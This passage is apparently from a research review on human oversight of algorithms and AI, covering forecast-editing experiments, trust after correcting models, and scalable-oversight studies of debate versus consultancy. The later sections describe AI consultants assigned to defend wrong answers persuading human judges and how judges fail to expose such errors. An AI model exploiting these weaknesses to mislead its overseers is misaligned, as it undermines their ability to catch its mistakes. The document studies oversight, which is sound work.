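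### Missing the worst recommendations

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) used the same student-ranking task to test whether people who can adjust a recommendation correct the bad ones. Most of their 292 participants in Switzerland were students at a technical university. Each predicted the ranks of 20 students in four blocks, and before each block chose whether to get recommendations from the statistical model or from another participant. Everyone learned that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. The researchers chose human recommendations that differed from the model's by at most two percentiles.

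The researchers randomly assigned 108 people to delegate, so the recommendation became their final answer. The other 184 could submit the recommendation unchanged or adjust it by any amount. Each person's bonus of up to 15 Swiss francs depended on one of their 20 predictions, picked at random. They got no feedback on their accuracy between predictions.

| | Delegated | Could adjust |
|---|---|---|
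| Chose the algorithm | 66% | 73% |
| Confidence in submitted predictions (0–100) | 41 | 48 |
| Average error in percentiles | 17.4 | 18.0 |

The option to adjust raised both the use of the algorithm and people's confidence by seven points, and made their predictions slightly worse. All three differences were statistically reliable. Taken at face value, this result goes further than the strong version of the claim, in which accuracy stays the same. But people rated their confidence at the end, and those who delegated were rating predictions they had done nothing to produce. A confidence score of 48 also doesn't mean that someone reported a 48% chance of being right, so the scores can't show whether anyone was overconfident.

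People who could adjust the recommendations changed 63% of them, usually by about 11 percentiles, but they changed the least accurate ones less often and by less. Sele and Chugunova counted the least accurate quarter of recommendations, those at least 26 percentiles off, as large errors. People adjusted 60% of these and 64% of the rest. When they adjusted a recommendation, they moved it by 9.6 percentiles if its error was large and by 11.3 if it was smaller.

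If every adjustment counts as flagging an error, the hit rate was 0.60 and the false-alarm rate 0.64, which gives a d′ of about −0.1. The adjustments therefore did not indicate which recommendations were badly wrong. This is a rough use of d′, since someone who changes a forecast by three percentiles may not think it is wrong.

Such blind edits lower accuracy because they add error to forecasts that were nearly right and, on average, don't improve those that were badly wrong. Suppose somebody moves a recommendation by 11 percentiles in a random direction. If it was off by 5, it ends up off by either 16 or 6, an average of 11, so the edit adds 6 percentiles of error on average. If it was off by 30, it ends up off by either 41 or 19, which still averages 30.

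The participants' edits were probably better than random ones. If the algorithm's errors followed a bell curve, random edits of 11 percentiles to 63% of its forecasts would have raised the average error by about 1.4 percentiles. The actual increase was 0.6. Participants seem to have known something about the students, but not enough to make up for the good forecasts they made worse.

They would also have struggled to do better on the worst cases. They saw the same profile that the model used, so when a student did far better than her profile suggested, nothing on the screen showed it. A doctor checking a draft is better placed if she has a chart that the model never saw. In research on supply-chain companies by Fildes and colleagues, which Dietvorst and colleagues cite, experts often reduced error when they made large adjustments to algorithms' forecasts, but they also made many small adjustments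 that didn't help.

### Wider use against bad edits

The two sets of results fit together once we separate what people gain by using a better algorithm more often from what they lose by editing it badly. Let u₀ be the share of people who use the algorithm when they can't edit it, and u₁ the share who use it when they can. Let H be the average error of people working alone, A the algorithm's average error, and L the error that edits add. Then:

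change in average error = u₁L − (u₁ − u₀)(H − A)

A negative result means the option to edit improves accuracy. The first term is the harm from edits, which only people who use the algorithm can make. The second is the benefit from people switching to the algorithm because they can edit it. The formula assumes that people who work alone are equally accurate whether or not they had the option to edit.

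Dietvorst and colleagues' third experiment provides plausible values. In its second round, where people chose their own method, those using the unchanged model were off by 18.20 percentiles on average and those using only their own forecasts by 24.50, so H − A is 6.30. People who edited freely were off by 20.25, which makes L 2.05. People who edited within the 10-percentile limit were off by 17.90, so their edits don't seem to have made the forecasts less accurate. The table combines some of these figures with the rates of use from the first two experiments, and includes one case with an invented L of 0.50.

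| Situation | Use without and with the option | Error added by edits | Change in average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few use the algorithm at first, free edits | 32%, 76% | 2.05 | −1.21 |
| About half use it at first, free edits | 47%, 71% | 2.05 | −0.06 |
| About half use it at first, cheaper edits | 47%, 71% | 0.50 | −1.16 |
| Everyone already uses it, free edits | 100%, 100% | 2.05 | +2.05 |

If few people would otherwise use the algorithm, allowing edits is worthwhile even when the edits are fairly bad. If about half would use it anyway, the harm from unrestricted edits cancels almost all the benefit of wider use. If everyone already uses it, allowing edits can't increase use, so it helps only if L is negative, meaning that people correct more error than they add. The figures come from different groups of people, some of whom chose their own method, so they illustrate the trade-off but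 don't measure it exactly.

In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, H − A was zero by design because the human and the algorithm were equally accurate. As the researchers note, raising the algorithm's share from 66% to 73% could not improve accuracy, so the only effect was the harm from people's edits. Their result shows that people can accept an algorithm more readily while failing to correct it, but not that letting people adjust a better algorithm lowers accuracy overall.

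Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) tested the formula again in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*. They asked 280 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals from the time and the weather, and offered them a model that was off by about 80 bikes on average. Of those who had to use the model unchanged or not at all, 51.1% used it, compared with 73.9% of those who could adjust its predictions by up to 50 bikes. The first group was off by an average of 128.3 bikes and the second by 109.5. A third group, which saw every prediction and could change it freely, was off by 100.0.

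If the model's error was 80 bikes in the hours people saw, the first group's result implies that people working alone were off by about 179. In that case, wider use of the model reduced the second group's error by about 22 bikes, and edits increased it by about four. The free editors did at least as well as the second group because they all worked with the model's predictions, but their edits made them about 20 bikes worse than the model on average. Bohlen and colleagues also showed half the participants charts of how the model worked, but this had no reliable effect on choice or accuracy.

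In these experiments, a tight limit on edits attracted people to the algorithm and stopped them from doing much damage, but such a limit also prevents overseers from correcting large errors. With a limit of two percentiles, a forecast that is off by 30 will still be off by at least 28, even if the reviewer sees the problem clearly. Similarly, if a hospital let doctors change the tone of a draft reply but not the dose, the doctors might be content and make few bad edits, but nobody could correct a dangerous dose. Forecasting experiments measure average error, whereas overseers are there largely to correct rare, serious errors.

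### A say in how the algorithm works

People can also influence an algorithm before it makes a prediction. *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) calls this "process control" and uses "outcome control" for the ability to appeal or change a prediction. Thibaut and Walker used "process control" for influence over the information that a judge considers, but here it means influence over how developers build the tool.

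In Cheng and Chouldechova's *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2023), people on two crowdsourcing sites could control the process, by choosing the algorithm that would learn from the data or changing which facts it used, or the outcome, by adjusting the algorithm's output. Choosing the algorithm reduced aversion, but changing its inputs did not. Having both kinds of control reduced aversion no more than having one. The experiment only partly reproduced the earlier finding about outcome control, so the size of that effect is somewhat uncertain, although Bohlen and colleagues later reproduced it clearly.

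Giving people both kinds of control adds nothing over giving them one, which is consistent with their indifference to the size of their adjustments. A little influence at any stage of the process may be enough to make an algorithm acceptable. If so, an organisation that wants people to use a good algorithm could let them choose between two versions of it but not adjust the forecasts, which would make L zero in the formula.

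Letting people choose the model might also do some good. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) reviews research in which control over a model's choice and settings made people more satisfied and less inclined to adjust its forecasts later. People did not always pick the best model, but they were often good at avoiding the worst. For an overseer, though, being less inclined to adjust has drawbacks as well as benefits. A doctor who helped choose the hospital's drafting model may trust its drafts more, but having chosen it does not help her spot a wrong dose in one of them.

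### When people and AI decide together

The experiments described so far compare people who have a say with people who do not. A larger body of research tests whether people working with AI do better than either would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Michelle Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024; not the Vaccaro of the social media studies) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after getting input from an AI.

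On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. These figures correspond roughly to the two ends of the uptake calculation. Letting people use the AI as they see fit is a clear gain over nobody using it, but a loss compared with relying entirely on the better performer.

When the human alone was better than the AI alone, the combination outperformed the human by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination underperformed the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that found both patterns in different tasks, even though the interface was the same and the AI was right 73% of the time in each task.

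| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. People who can barely tell fake reviews from real ones also can't tell which of the AI's verdicts to overrule. This is a problem for overseeing systems that outperform their overseers, because a final say is then most likely to lower accuracy. The doctor's final say is less likely to do so if she still knows more about doses than the model does.

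The results also depended on the type of task. Combinations lost 0.27 standard deviations when people chose among fixed options and gained 0.19 when people created something, such as a text, though so few experiments studied creation tasks that the gain could be due to chance. Editing a reply is closer to creating something, while judging whether it is safe to send is a choice among fixed options.

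The losses had shown some sign of shrinking. As *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out, Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in studies from 2022 and 2023. But the team's October 2026 update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), found a loss again. It covers 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, almost all of them new. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 results, because most experiments didn't test the AI by itself. AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction, and the researchers checked small samples of the work.

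In the update, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. So it may be better to give reviewers the parts they are good at than a final say over everything. But this result comes from comparing different experiments, so other differences between them may explain it.

People might also use a final say better if they found out when they were wrong. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (2025), Berger, Burton and colleagues re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 had told participants the right answers as they went along. In those studies, people and AI together tended to do slightly better than the better of the two alone, by 0.12 standard deviations, while in the others they tended to do worse, by 0.17. The evidence for a difference was tentative overall, but stronger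 where the AI also gave explanations. Explanations went with a gain of 0.30 when people got feedback and a loss of 0.31 when they did not.

No study in the set varied feedback experimentally, so these figures can't show that feedback caused the improvement. It is a plausible cause, because someone who never learns the outcome can't find out which of her edits helped. Sele and Chugunova chose not to give feedback, reasoning that people who use algorithms to make decisions often don't learn right away whether a prediction was correct. A doctor who softens a sentence in a message to a patient but misses a wrong dose may likewise hear nothing for weeks, or may never hear if the patient doesn't connect the harm with the message.

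## Correcting a model's mistakes

Unlike editing a forecast, which changes one answer, correcting a model is meant to improve its later answers too. In a 2020 experiment, people trusted a model less when they could correct it, even though people are more willing to use algorithms they can adjust. This is the best evidence that having a say does not always inflate trust.

### Drawing boxes around faces

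Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, asked 153 people to review 90 images in which an AI system had supposedly drawn a box around every human face. The researchers had prepared the boxes by hand and put errors in 18 of the images, such as a missed face or a box around something else. One group only marked each image as right or wrong and was told that the model would not use their answers. The other group also fixed the errors by deleting boxes and drawing new ones, and was told that the system would learn from their corrections. Within each group, the system got better over three rounds for some people, got worse for others and stayed the same for the rest.

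Earlier studies found that people prefer systems they can correct, but in many of them the corrections improved the system, so people may have preferred it because it was better. In this study the corrections had no effect on the system, and people who made them rated it as less accurate than people who only marked images did, and trusted it less. Judging from the test statistics, both differences were a little over 0.4 standard deviations. They appeared whether or not the system improved, so a doctor who keeps correcting a drafting model might trust it less than a colleague who only flags its errors, even while it gets better.

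Only one of the two groups fixed errors, and only that group believed that the system was learning from them. In July 2026 the team reported three further experiments, the first of which separated these two factors. In it, 107 workers from Amazon's crowdsourcing site reviewed three rounds of 30 images, and the system was right 80% of the time in every round. Some workers only marked images as right or wrong, and others also redrew the boxes. Within each group, the team told some workers that the system would update between rounds, and a 45-second pause made this more believable. It told the others that their answers would go to researchers for quality control.

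Telling people that the system was learning had no reliable effect on anything the researchers measured. For estimated accuracy, the p-value was 0.68, so chance alone would often produce a difference as large as the one they saw. However, the people told this only half believed it. They gave an average of 4.71 out of 7, not far above the neutral point of 4, when asked whether the system correctly used their feedback. The effect might have been larger if they had believed it more firmly.

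Redrawing the boxes had a less clear effect than in 2020. People who redrew them rated the change in the system less favorably than people who only marked images (F(1, 103) = 3.95, p just under 0.05). The difference in estimated accuracy was almost as large but narrowly missed statistical significance (F(1, 103) = 3.71). The two results are so close that it matters little that only one passed the threshold. The groups did not clearly differ in trust, which the researchers measured with statements such as "The system performs reliably".

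So the finding that correcting errors lowers trust comes from the 2020 experiment, although the team's summary of its newer work repeats it. The new experiment isn't an independent check, because two of its four groups came from the 2020 data. This reuse shouldn't bias the main comparisons. Each compares one pair of groups, one old and one new, with another such pair, so a change in the crowd workers over the years would affect both sides equally.

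In all four groups, people's estimates of the system's accuracy fell between the first round and the third, while its true accuracy stayed at 80%.

### Choosing which words matter

Feedback on whether an image contains a face in a particular place is objective because there is one right answer. Feedback is subjective when reasonable people could disagree, for example about how formal a doctor's message should sound. The team suspected that correcting errors lowers trust only when the feedback is objective, and used a more subjective task in its other two experiments.

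Participants read textbook passages that a simple statistical model had classified as history or computer science. The screen showed the five words that had contributed most to each classification. To give the model noticeable flaws, the researchers had trained it on only the first 70% of each book and made it treat "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture" as signs of history. The model was right 80% of the time in each of three rounds of 15 passages.

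One group reviewed the output for quality control and had no reason to think the model would change. A second group corrected wrong classifications and rated how relevant the five words were. A third did the same and also edited the list of words, choosing and ordering the ones they considered most important. The second and third groups were told that the model would update between rounds, but it never did.

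The second experiment had 144 crowd workers, all of whom saw the passages in the same order. The third had 94 computer science students and varied the order, in case the original one had affected the results.

| | Faces | Text, crowd workers | Text, students |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 107 | 144 | 94 |
| Outputs each person reviewed | 90 | 45 | 45 |
| Effect of type of feedback on estimated accuracy | Narrowly missed significance | None found (p = 0.39) | None found (p = 0.42) |
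| Effect of type of feedback on trust | None found | None found (p = 0.43) | None found (p = 0.23) |
| Estimated accuracy from first to third round | Fell | Rose | Rose |
| Variation in these estimates linked to the round | 2% | 17% | 5% |

Neither text experiment found that giving feedback lowered trust or estimated accuracy. In both, people came to think the model was getting more accurate, though it was not. The students also rated its five words as more relevant by the third round.

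Having a say probably did not cause the mistaken impression of improvement. People who gave no feedback had it too, and the apparent improvement did not differ reliably between the groups. The researchers suggest that people gradually adopted the model's way of thinking because they kept seeing its reasons. The fixed order of the passages may also explain part of the apparent improvement among the crowd workers, since the improvement was much smaller among the students, who saw the passages in varying orders. But the students might have differed from the crowd workers for other reasons.

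These two experiments are weaker evidence that feedback does no harm than the table might suggest, because both could easily have missed a real effect. If editing the word list had lowered trust by 0.4 standard deviations, about as much as fixing errors did in 2020, the second experiment would have had roughly a 50% chance of detecting the drop and the third about 35%.

### Why fixing errors might lower trust

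The team's explanation is that people remember the errors they fix. Someone who deletes a box and draws another spends longer on the mistake than someone who only marks the image as wrong, so she recalls mistakes more easily when she estimates how often the system fails. Someone giving subjective feedback thinks about how she would do the task herself and feels that she is teaching the system to work her way. Consistent with this second part, Parra and Brusilovsky (2015) found that people who could adjust how a system recommended papers judged the same recommendations to be more relevant.

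Disappointment is another possible cause, since people can resent having a say when nobody listens, and those who fixed boxes in the later experiment saw no improvement. But people who expected the system to learn from them were no more negative than people who expected nothing. In the 2020 study, correcting errors lowered trust even when the system improved.

Effort is harder to rule out. Honeycutt and colleagues suggested in 2020 that people may rate a system lower because redrawing boxes is tedious. Their design cannot separate effort from memory of the errors, because redrawing a box both takes effort and draws attention to the error. Editing a list of words is also tedious and did not lower trust, which counts a little against effort. But people could edit words whether the classification was right or wrong, while those reviewing faces had extra work only when the system had failed.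 Researchers could test this by making people redraw some boxes that were already correct. If trust fell just as much, the cause would be the effort rather than memory of the errors.

The text experiments also contain a result that doesn't fit the distinction between objective and subjective feedback very well. Whether a passage comes from a history book is as objective as whether an image contains a face, yet people who corrected the model's classifications of passages showed no loss of trust. Because there are only two subjects to choose from, correcting the model takes hardly longer than marking it wrong. The time people spend on each error may therefore matter more than whether the question has a single right answer.

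The materials differed in other ways that could explain the results. Only the text model's answers came with reasons. A missed face is also obvious, while someone who sees which words led a text model to a wrong answer may find the mistake understandable. The researchers acknowledge that they never varied subjectivity on its own.

### When feedback raises trust

*No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments that varied feedback and explanations separately. Participants imagined having to sort their boss's emails into hockey and baseball, and reviewed a model's decisions on 20 of them. Some gave the model no feedback, some confirmed or corrected each classification, and some named three words that the model should rely on. Half of each group also saw the three words that had influenced the model most. Participants who gave feedback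 were told that the model would use it once they had reviewed all 20 emails.

In the first experiment, with 178 people, the weak model got five of the 20 emails wrong. Giving either kind of feedback raised people's trust and reduced their frustration, compared with giving none. Yet people who suggested words rated the model as less accurate than people who gave no feedback did. Explanations lowered trust and increased frustration, largely because they showed how poor the model's reasons were.

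These results fit poorly with the idea that objective corrections lower trust and subjective ones do not. Correcting a classification, which is objective, raised trust, while choosing the most useful words, which is partly a matter of opinion, lowered perceived accuracy. The wording of the questions may explain why trust and perceived accuracy moved in opposite directions. The accuracy question was whether the model "is able to" tell the two sports apart, and the trust question was whether people "would trust" it to sort their boss's emails. People may have thought the model made many mistakes but would be reliable once it had learned from them.

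Their optimism had some basis. When Smith-Renner and colleagues later applied the feedback, corrected classifications raised the weak model's accuracy from 76.5% to an average of 83.6%, and suggested words raised it to 86.2%. But many participants who gave no feedback also expected the model to improve. When shown an email that the model had misclassified, 53% of them thought the model would now classify it correctly, compared with 82% of those who had given feedback. One participant explained that "these programs get better as they function and learn algorithms". A general belief that AI improves with use could also have contributed to the apparent improvement in the textbook experiments.

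The second experiment had 180 people and a better model, which got only two of the 20 emails wrong. Feedback no longer had a clear overall effect on trust. Among people who saw no explanations, those who had to suggest words trusted the model less than those who gave no feedback. They may have seen little reason to spend time improving a model that was nearly always right, or felt unable to help without knowing how it worked. Their suggestions would have raised the model's accuracy only from 94.4% to 95.8%.

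*When AI moderates online content* (Molina and Sundar, 2022) also found that people trusted an algorithm more when they could give it feedback, because they felt they had more influence. The algorithm moderated harmful posts, a task in which people often disagree about the right answer. According to Penn State, some of the 676 participants could suggest changes to the algorithm, others could only see how it worked, and the rest could do neither.

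People can feel they have shaped a model without having improved it. Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, studied people who chose which features a model should use to judge whether a text was positive or negative. On average, their changes did not make the model more accurate, and some changes risked making it worse on new texts by fitting it too closely to the examples people had seen. Smith-Renner and colleagues' participants did improve the weak model, so whether people's changes help depends largely on how good the model already is and on what they change.

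Subjective feedback may therefore be the kind most likely to raise trust without good reason. Suppose a hospital lets doctors teach a drafting model their preferred tone, and the model learns it. A doctor might then also trust the model's doses more, though she taught it nothing about doses. None of these experiments tested whether trust spreads from one aspect of an output to another.

### Distrusting the system and catching its errors

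None of these experiments measured how sure people were of their own verdicts, so none can refute the claim that having a say inflates overseers' confidence, even where it lowered their trust in the system. A doctor who has corrected six wrong doses this week may trust the model less but trust her own ability to spot errors more. If she has missed a seventh, her distrust of the model has not protected the patient, and her confidence in herself may make her less likely to check again.

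The researchers recorded whether people noticed the system's errors, but reported no comparison of error detection between groups with different feedback options. In the three 2026 experiments, they excluded anyone who recognised fewer than 75% of the system's errors or fewer than 75% of its correct outputs. Only 19 of 364 people failed this test, so most errors must have been easy to see. Everyone who passed had a d′ of at least about 1.35. Smith-Renner and colleagues asked participants for the right category of every email. Over 90% of the answers were correct, 1% were wrong, and the rest were "not sure".

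Lower trust could still change how many errors people catch, because someone who expects more errors has reason to flag more readily. Take a reviewer with a d′ of 1.5 who thinks a missed error and a false alarm are equally bad. If she knows that the system is right 80% of the time and sets the best criterion for that rate, she will flag 43% of the wrong outputs and 5% of the sound ones. If correcting errors has led her to believe, wrongly, that the system is right only 75% of the time, she will set a lower criterion and flag 51% of the wrong outputs and 7% of the sound ones. She catches more errors but is no better at telling wrong outputs from sound ones. Her undue pessimism would help where a miss does much more harm than a false alarm, as with drug doses.

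Correcting a model might also affect d′ by changing what people look at. In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020) studied people who labelled examples to train a model. Some saw the model's prediction first, either alone or with an explanation. Explanations helped people match their trust to the model's quality, but also drew their judgements towards the model's and took more mental effort. A reviewer who starts from the model's answer may therefore overlook an error that she would have avoided by working out the answer herself. But Ghai and colleagues cite an earlier study by Rosenthal and Dey in which people labelled examples more accurately when they saw the system's prediction and only had to confirm or reject it.

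The same kind of system can give its overseer a misleading sample. To learn efficiently, it often selects for human review the cases where its predictions are least certain, which are also those it is most likely to get wrong. A doctor who sees only those cases would think the model worse than it is, even if she remembered every case perfectly. She would also need to review some randomly chosen drafts to judge how often it errs.

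In *Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback*, Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence on whether correcting errors improves people's reviews. They gave 136 people half an hour to check up to 100 AI-written descriptions of short videos. Half the descriptions contained at least one error. Each person used one of four methods: answering yes or no, selecting the wrong words, replacing the wrong words, or writing freely.

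The researchers scored each response by how many parts of the description it handled correctly. People who replaced wrong words took far longer than people who answered yes or no, but their scores were not reliably higher. Free writing scored highest overall, 0.83 standard deviations above yes-or-no answers. However, its scores dropped sharply in the last quarter of the session, to below those for selecting or replacing words. People writing freely also sped up then, so they may have been tired or bored.

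These scores are only a rough guide to error detection. A yes-or-no answer could score only 0 or 1, while people who replaced words or wrote freely could get partial credit, and extra credit for adding accurate details. The main analysis also left out descriptions that were entirely right, so it does not measure false alarms. Shahriari and colleagues did not measure trust or confidence.

They did find a different benefit from corrections. Models trained on corrected words or free writing became the most accurate at checking descriptions, though training on yes-or-no answers also worked well and the test used only ten videos. Asking doctors to fix wrong doses instead of just flagging them might therefore improve the next version of a drafting model, even if it doesn't help the doctors find more errors in the current drafts.

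## Questioning an AI before judging its answer

A reviewer who questions a model is still making up her mind, unlike one who corrects it after deciding it is wrong. Of the ways to give her a say, questioning is also the most likely to tell her something new, so it ought to improve her accuracy the most. However, in studies by Heath and Gonzalez, people who talked with others before predicting sports results became more confident but no more accurate.

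Most experiments on questioning an AI come from research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that know more than the people checking them. Researchers usually compare two ways for an AI to inform a judge. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and the judge picks one. In consultancy, one model argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to accept it. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018, hoping that a lie would be easier to refute than to keep up. A consultant has no opponent, so the judge has to expose any falsehood through her own questions.

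In most of these experiments, the researchers assign the consultant's answer at random, so half the consultants defend a wrong one. Real systems rarely work like this. A drafting model proposes the dose it rates best, and is usually right. As *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out, consultancy can look artificially weak when the consultant must defend an answer it would not have chosen.

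### Asking compared with only reading

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) provides the cleanest test of whether asking questions helps. Its judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they could not read, choosing between the right answer and a tempting wrong one. The debaters were copies of GPT-4 Turbo that could read the whole story and quote from it, and software marked which quotes were genuine. The judges therefore knew much less about the stories than the models did, as overseers of advanced systems may.

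Each debate had three rounds. In the static version, the judge read the finished transcript and chose an answer. In the interactive version, the judge could also steer the argument twice, by commenting or asking either debater questions between rounds. The debaters could write 900 words in total in both versions, so judges who asked questions did not get longer arguments.

The researchers trained 30 judges and kept the 21 who agreed most with the others and gave the best explanations for their choices. In the final test, these judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions, split about equally among static and interactive versions of debate and consultancy. They got no feedback during the test.

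Judges in debates were equally accurate, at about 88%, whether they could ask questions or only read. People who saw no arguments got 60% right. In consultancies, judges got 78% right, and Khan and colleagues again found no significant difference between judges who asked questions and those who only read. GPT-4 Turbo asked the questions in the read-only consultancies, so judges did about as well with a model's questions as with their own.

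With roughly 240 judgements in each version of debate, the true difference could be up to about six percentage points either way. Questioning may have helped or hurt a little, but it clearly did not help a lot. This surprised the researchers, because judges could direct the debaters to whatever they were most unsure about.

One likely reason is that a debater's opponent already challenges its claims. Another is the word limit, because answering the judge's question left less room for other arguments. Unanswered questions also caused few mistakes. When judges got a debate wrong, the researchers found that the honest debater had chosen poor quotes in 67% of cases, the judge had been inattentive in 25%, and the honest debater had failed to address a judge's concern in only 5%. That last figure includes debates in which the judge could not ask questions, so the share among interactive debates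 may be about twice as high.

In 74% of consultancy errors, by contrast, the judge failed to get the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. If a consultant produces no evidence against its answer, there may be none, or the consultant may be leaving it out. A doctor who asks a model whether anything in a patient's record rules out a dose has the same difficulty, because the model will answer "no" both when nothing in the record does and when it has overlooked a line that does.

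The judges gave their answers as probabilities between 5% and 95%, and they were underconfident in both versions of debate. In static debates, judges were at least 75% sure of 65% of their answers, and 94% of those were right. It follows that about 77% of the remaining answers were right, although the judges were less than 75% sure of each. Khan and colleagues saw no significant differences between the two versions, so they combined them when comparing judges' confidence and calibration.

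This experiment therefore does not support the claim that having a say inflates confidence. But the researchers had selected the judges partly for good reasoning, and the judges had weeks of practice, so an untrained reviewer who questions a model for the first time might react differently. The researchers also did not ask the judges how much control they felt.

GPT-4 Turbo is also several generations old. In the same project, AI judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as single consultants became more persuasive. If people respond the same way, questioning a single model has become riskier since 2024. The AI judges also did worse in debates when a model could question the debaters, so the result for people may be more favourable to questioning than the result for AI judges.

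### Confidence after debates and consultancies

Other experiments measured calibration but let every judge ask questions. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the judges also decided when to stop. The participants were 19 people at New York University, most of them student debaters, and they used the same kind of story questions. Either people or GPT-4 argued the cases. The judges were best calibrated after debates between people, with an expected calibration error of 0.11, compared with 0.17 after consultancies with people. In every format, they were overconfident when they claimed to be more than 90% sure.

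The scoring rule makes the cost of poor calibration visible. A judge's score was

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability she finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of times she chose to continue. Somebody who said 50% and stopped at once would score −1. Judges of debates between copies of GPT-4 scored −1.20 on average, or about −1.0 without the penalty for continuing. Yet they were right 78% of the time. If they had simply said 78% every time, they would have averaged −0.76 before the penalty. Their stated probabilities matched their accuracy so poorly that, by this measure, they gained nothing from the debates.

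Letting judges decide when to end a debate may have caused some errors. In 25% of the mistakes in human debates, the judge had stopped after a single round, before either side could answer the other. In another 8%, the judge had stopped immediately after changing her mind. Michael and colleagues suggest making judges wait for one more round in such cases. These figures don't prove that stopping early did harm, because they don't include the cases where judges stopped early and were right.

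Being able to ask questions also did not protect judges from skilled deception. Human consultants who defended a wrong answer persuaded the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time, but that reflects how badly it argued for falsehoods in 2023 more than how well people can question a model now.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 judges who already had opinions about COVID-19, half mainstream and half sceptical, to assess factual claims about the disease. Either two copies of GPT-4o debated a claim or one argued for a side chosen at random. Judges could ask questions in both formats, and they gave a verdict and a confidence rating before and after each session.

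Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1% and improved the Brier score from 0.272 to 0.231. Accuracy was 61.4% before consultancy and 60.0% after, while the Brier score worsened from 0.266 to 0.335. That is worse than the 0.25 a judge would get by always answering 50%. Judges who had questioned a consultant were especially overconfident when they were more than 80% sure.

Confidence also rose among judges who stayed wrong. Judges with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after a consultancy became 20.0% more confident on average, compared with 9.9% for those who were wrong before and after a debate. When judges began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, only 49.3% still had the right answer at the end, even though they could question the consultant throughout.

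| Experiment and format | Could judges ask questions? | Final accuracy | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, debate | Half of the time | 88% | Underconfident |
| Khan and colleagues, consultancy | Half of the time | 78% | Worse than in debate |
| Michael and colleagues, human debate | Always | 84% | Calibration error 0.11 |
| Michael and colleagues, human consultancy | Always | 74% | Calibration error 0.17 |
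| Michael and colleagues, AI debate | Always | 78% | Calibration error 0.16 |
| Michael and colleagues, AI consultancy | Always | 80% | Calibration error 0.17 |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | Always | 70.1% | Brier score 0.231 |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | Always | 60.0% | Brier score 0.335 |

In all three experiments, human judges' confidence matched their accuracy better after debate than after consultancy, though the difference was tiny in the 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 wrote the arguments. Judges in both formats could usually ask questions, so hearing the other side explains this pattern better than having a say does.

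*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also found that debate helps people. Human judges were right 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.61% after it, and their most confident final judgements were more reliable than the others. On related subtopics, accuracy rose from 50.56% to 58.43%, but a difference of that size could easily be chance. These figures compare judges before and after a debate, so they measure the effect of the debate, not the effect of asking questions.

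### Conversations with a single model

Most people who check an AI's answer can question only the model that chose it. Recchia and colleagues tested this more realistic situation in *Confirmation bias*. In their first study, 192 people each answered four difficult two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They gave a probability for each answer, questioned GPT-3.5 freely, then gave their probabilities again.

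The instructions told people that the assistant was usually but not always right. They also taught ways to find its errors, such as resetting the conversation and asking again to see whether it contradicted itself. For each person, the assistant's own answer was right on exactly three of the four questions.

After the conversations, the average probability people gave to the model's answer had risen from 0.53 to 0.81. Their accuracy had risen from 0.55 to 0.71, which was reliably below the model's 0.75, the score they would have had if they had accepted every answer without asking anything.

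The first pair of figures measures belief in the model's answer, which is closer to trust than to confidence in one's own verdict, so the figures should not be read as a 28-point rise in confidence and a 16-point rise in accuracy. Someone who confidently rejects the model's answer would give it a low probability. The researchers also averaged the probabilities on a log-odds scale, which gives extra weight to extreme values, so the 0.81 is not directly comparable with the model's accuracy of 0.75.

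The results do allow a rough estimate of error detection. Each of the 192 people faced one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of them (38%) answered it correctly. People rejected the model's answer in about 18% of the cases where it was right. If every rejection counts as flagging an error, d′ was about 0.6 and the criterion c was also about 0.6. People could tell wrong answers from right ones a little, but they needed a lot of evidence before rejecting one.

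Questioning accounts for only some of the 72 successes. In 20, the model supported the right answer during the conversation, although it had given the wrong one when the researchers asked it directly. In 40, people drew out a contradiction, pieced together the right answer from several replies, or both. So people exposed roughly one in five of the model's errors by questioning it, even after training in how to do so.

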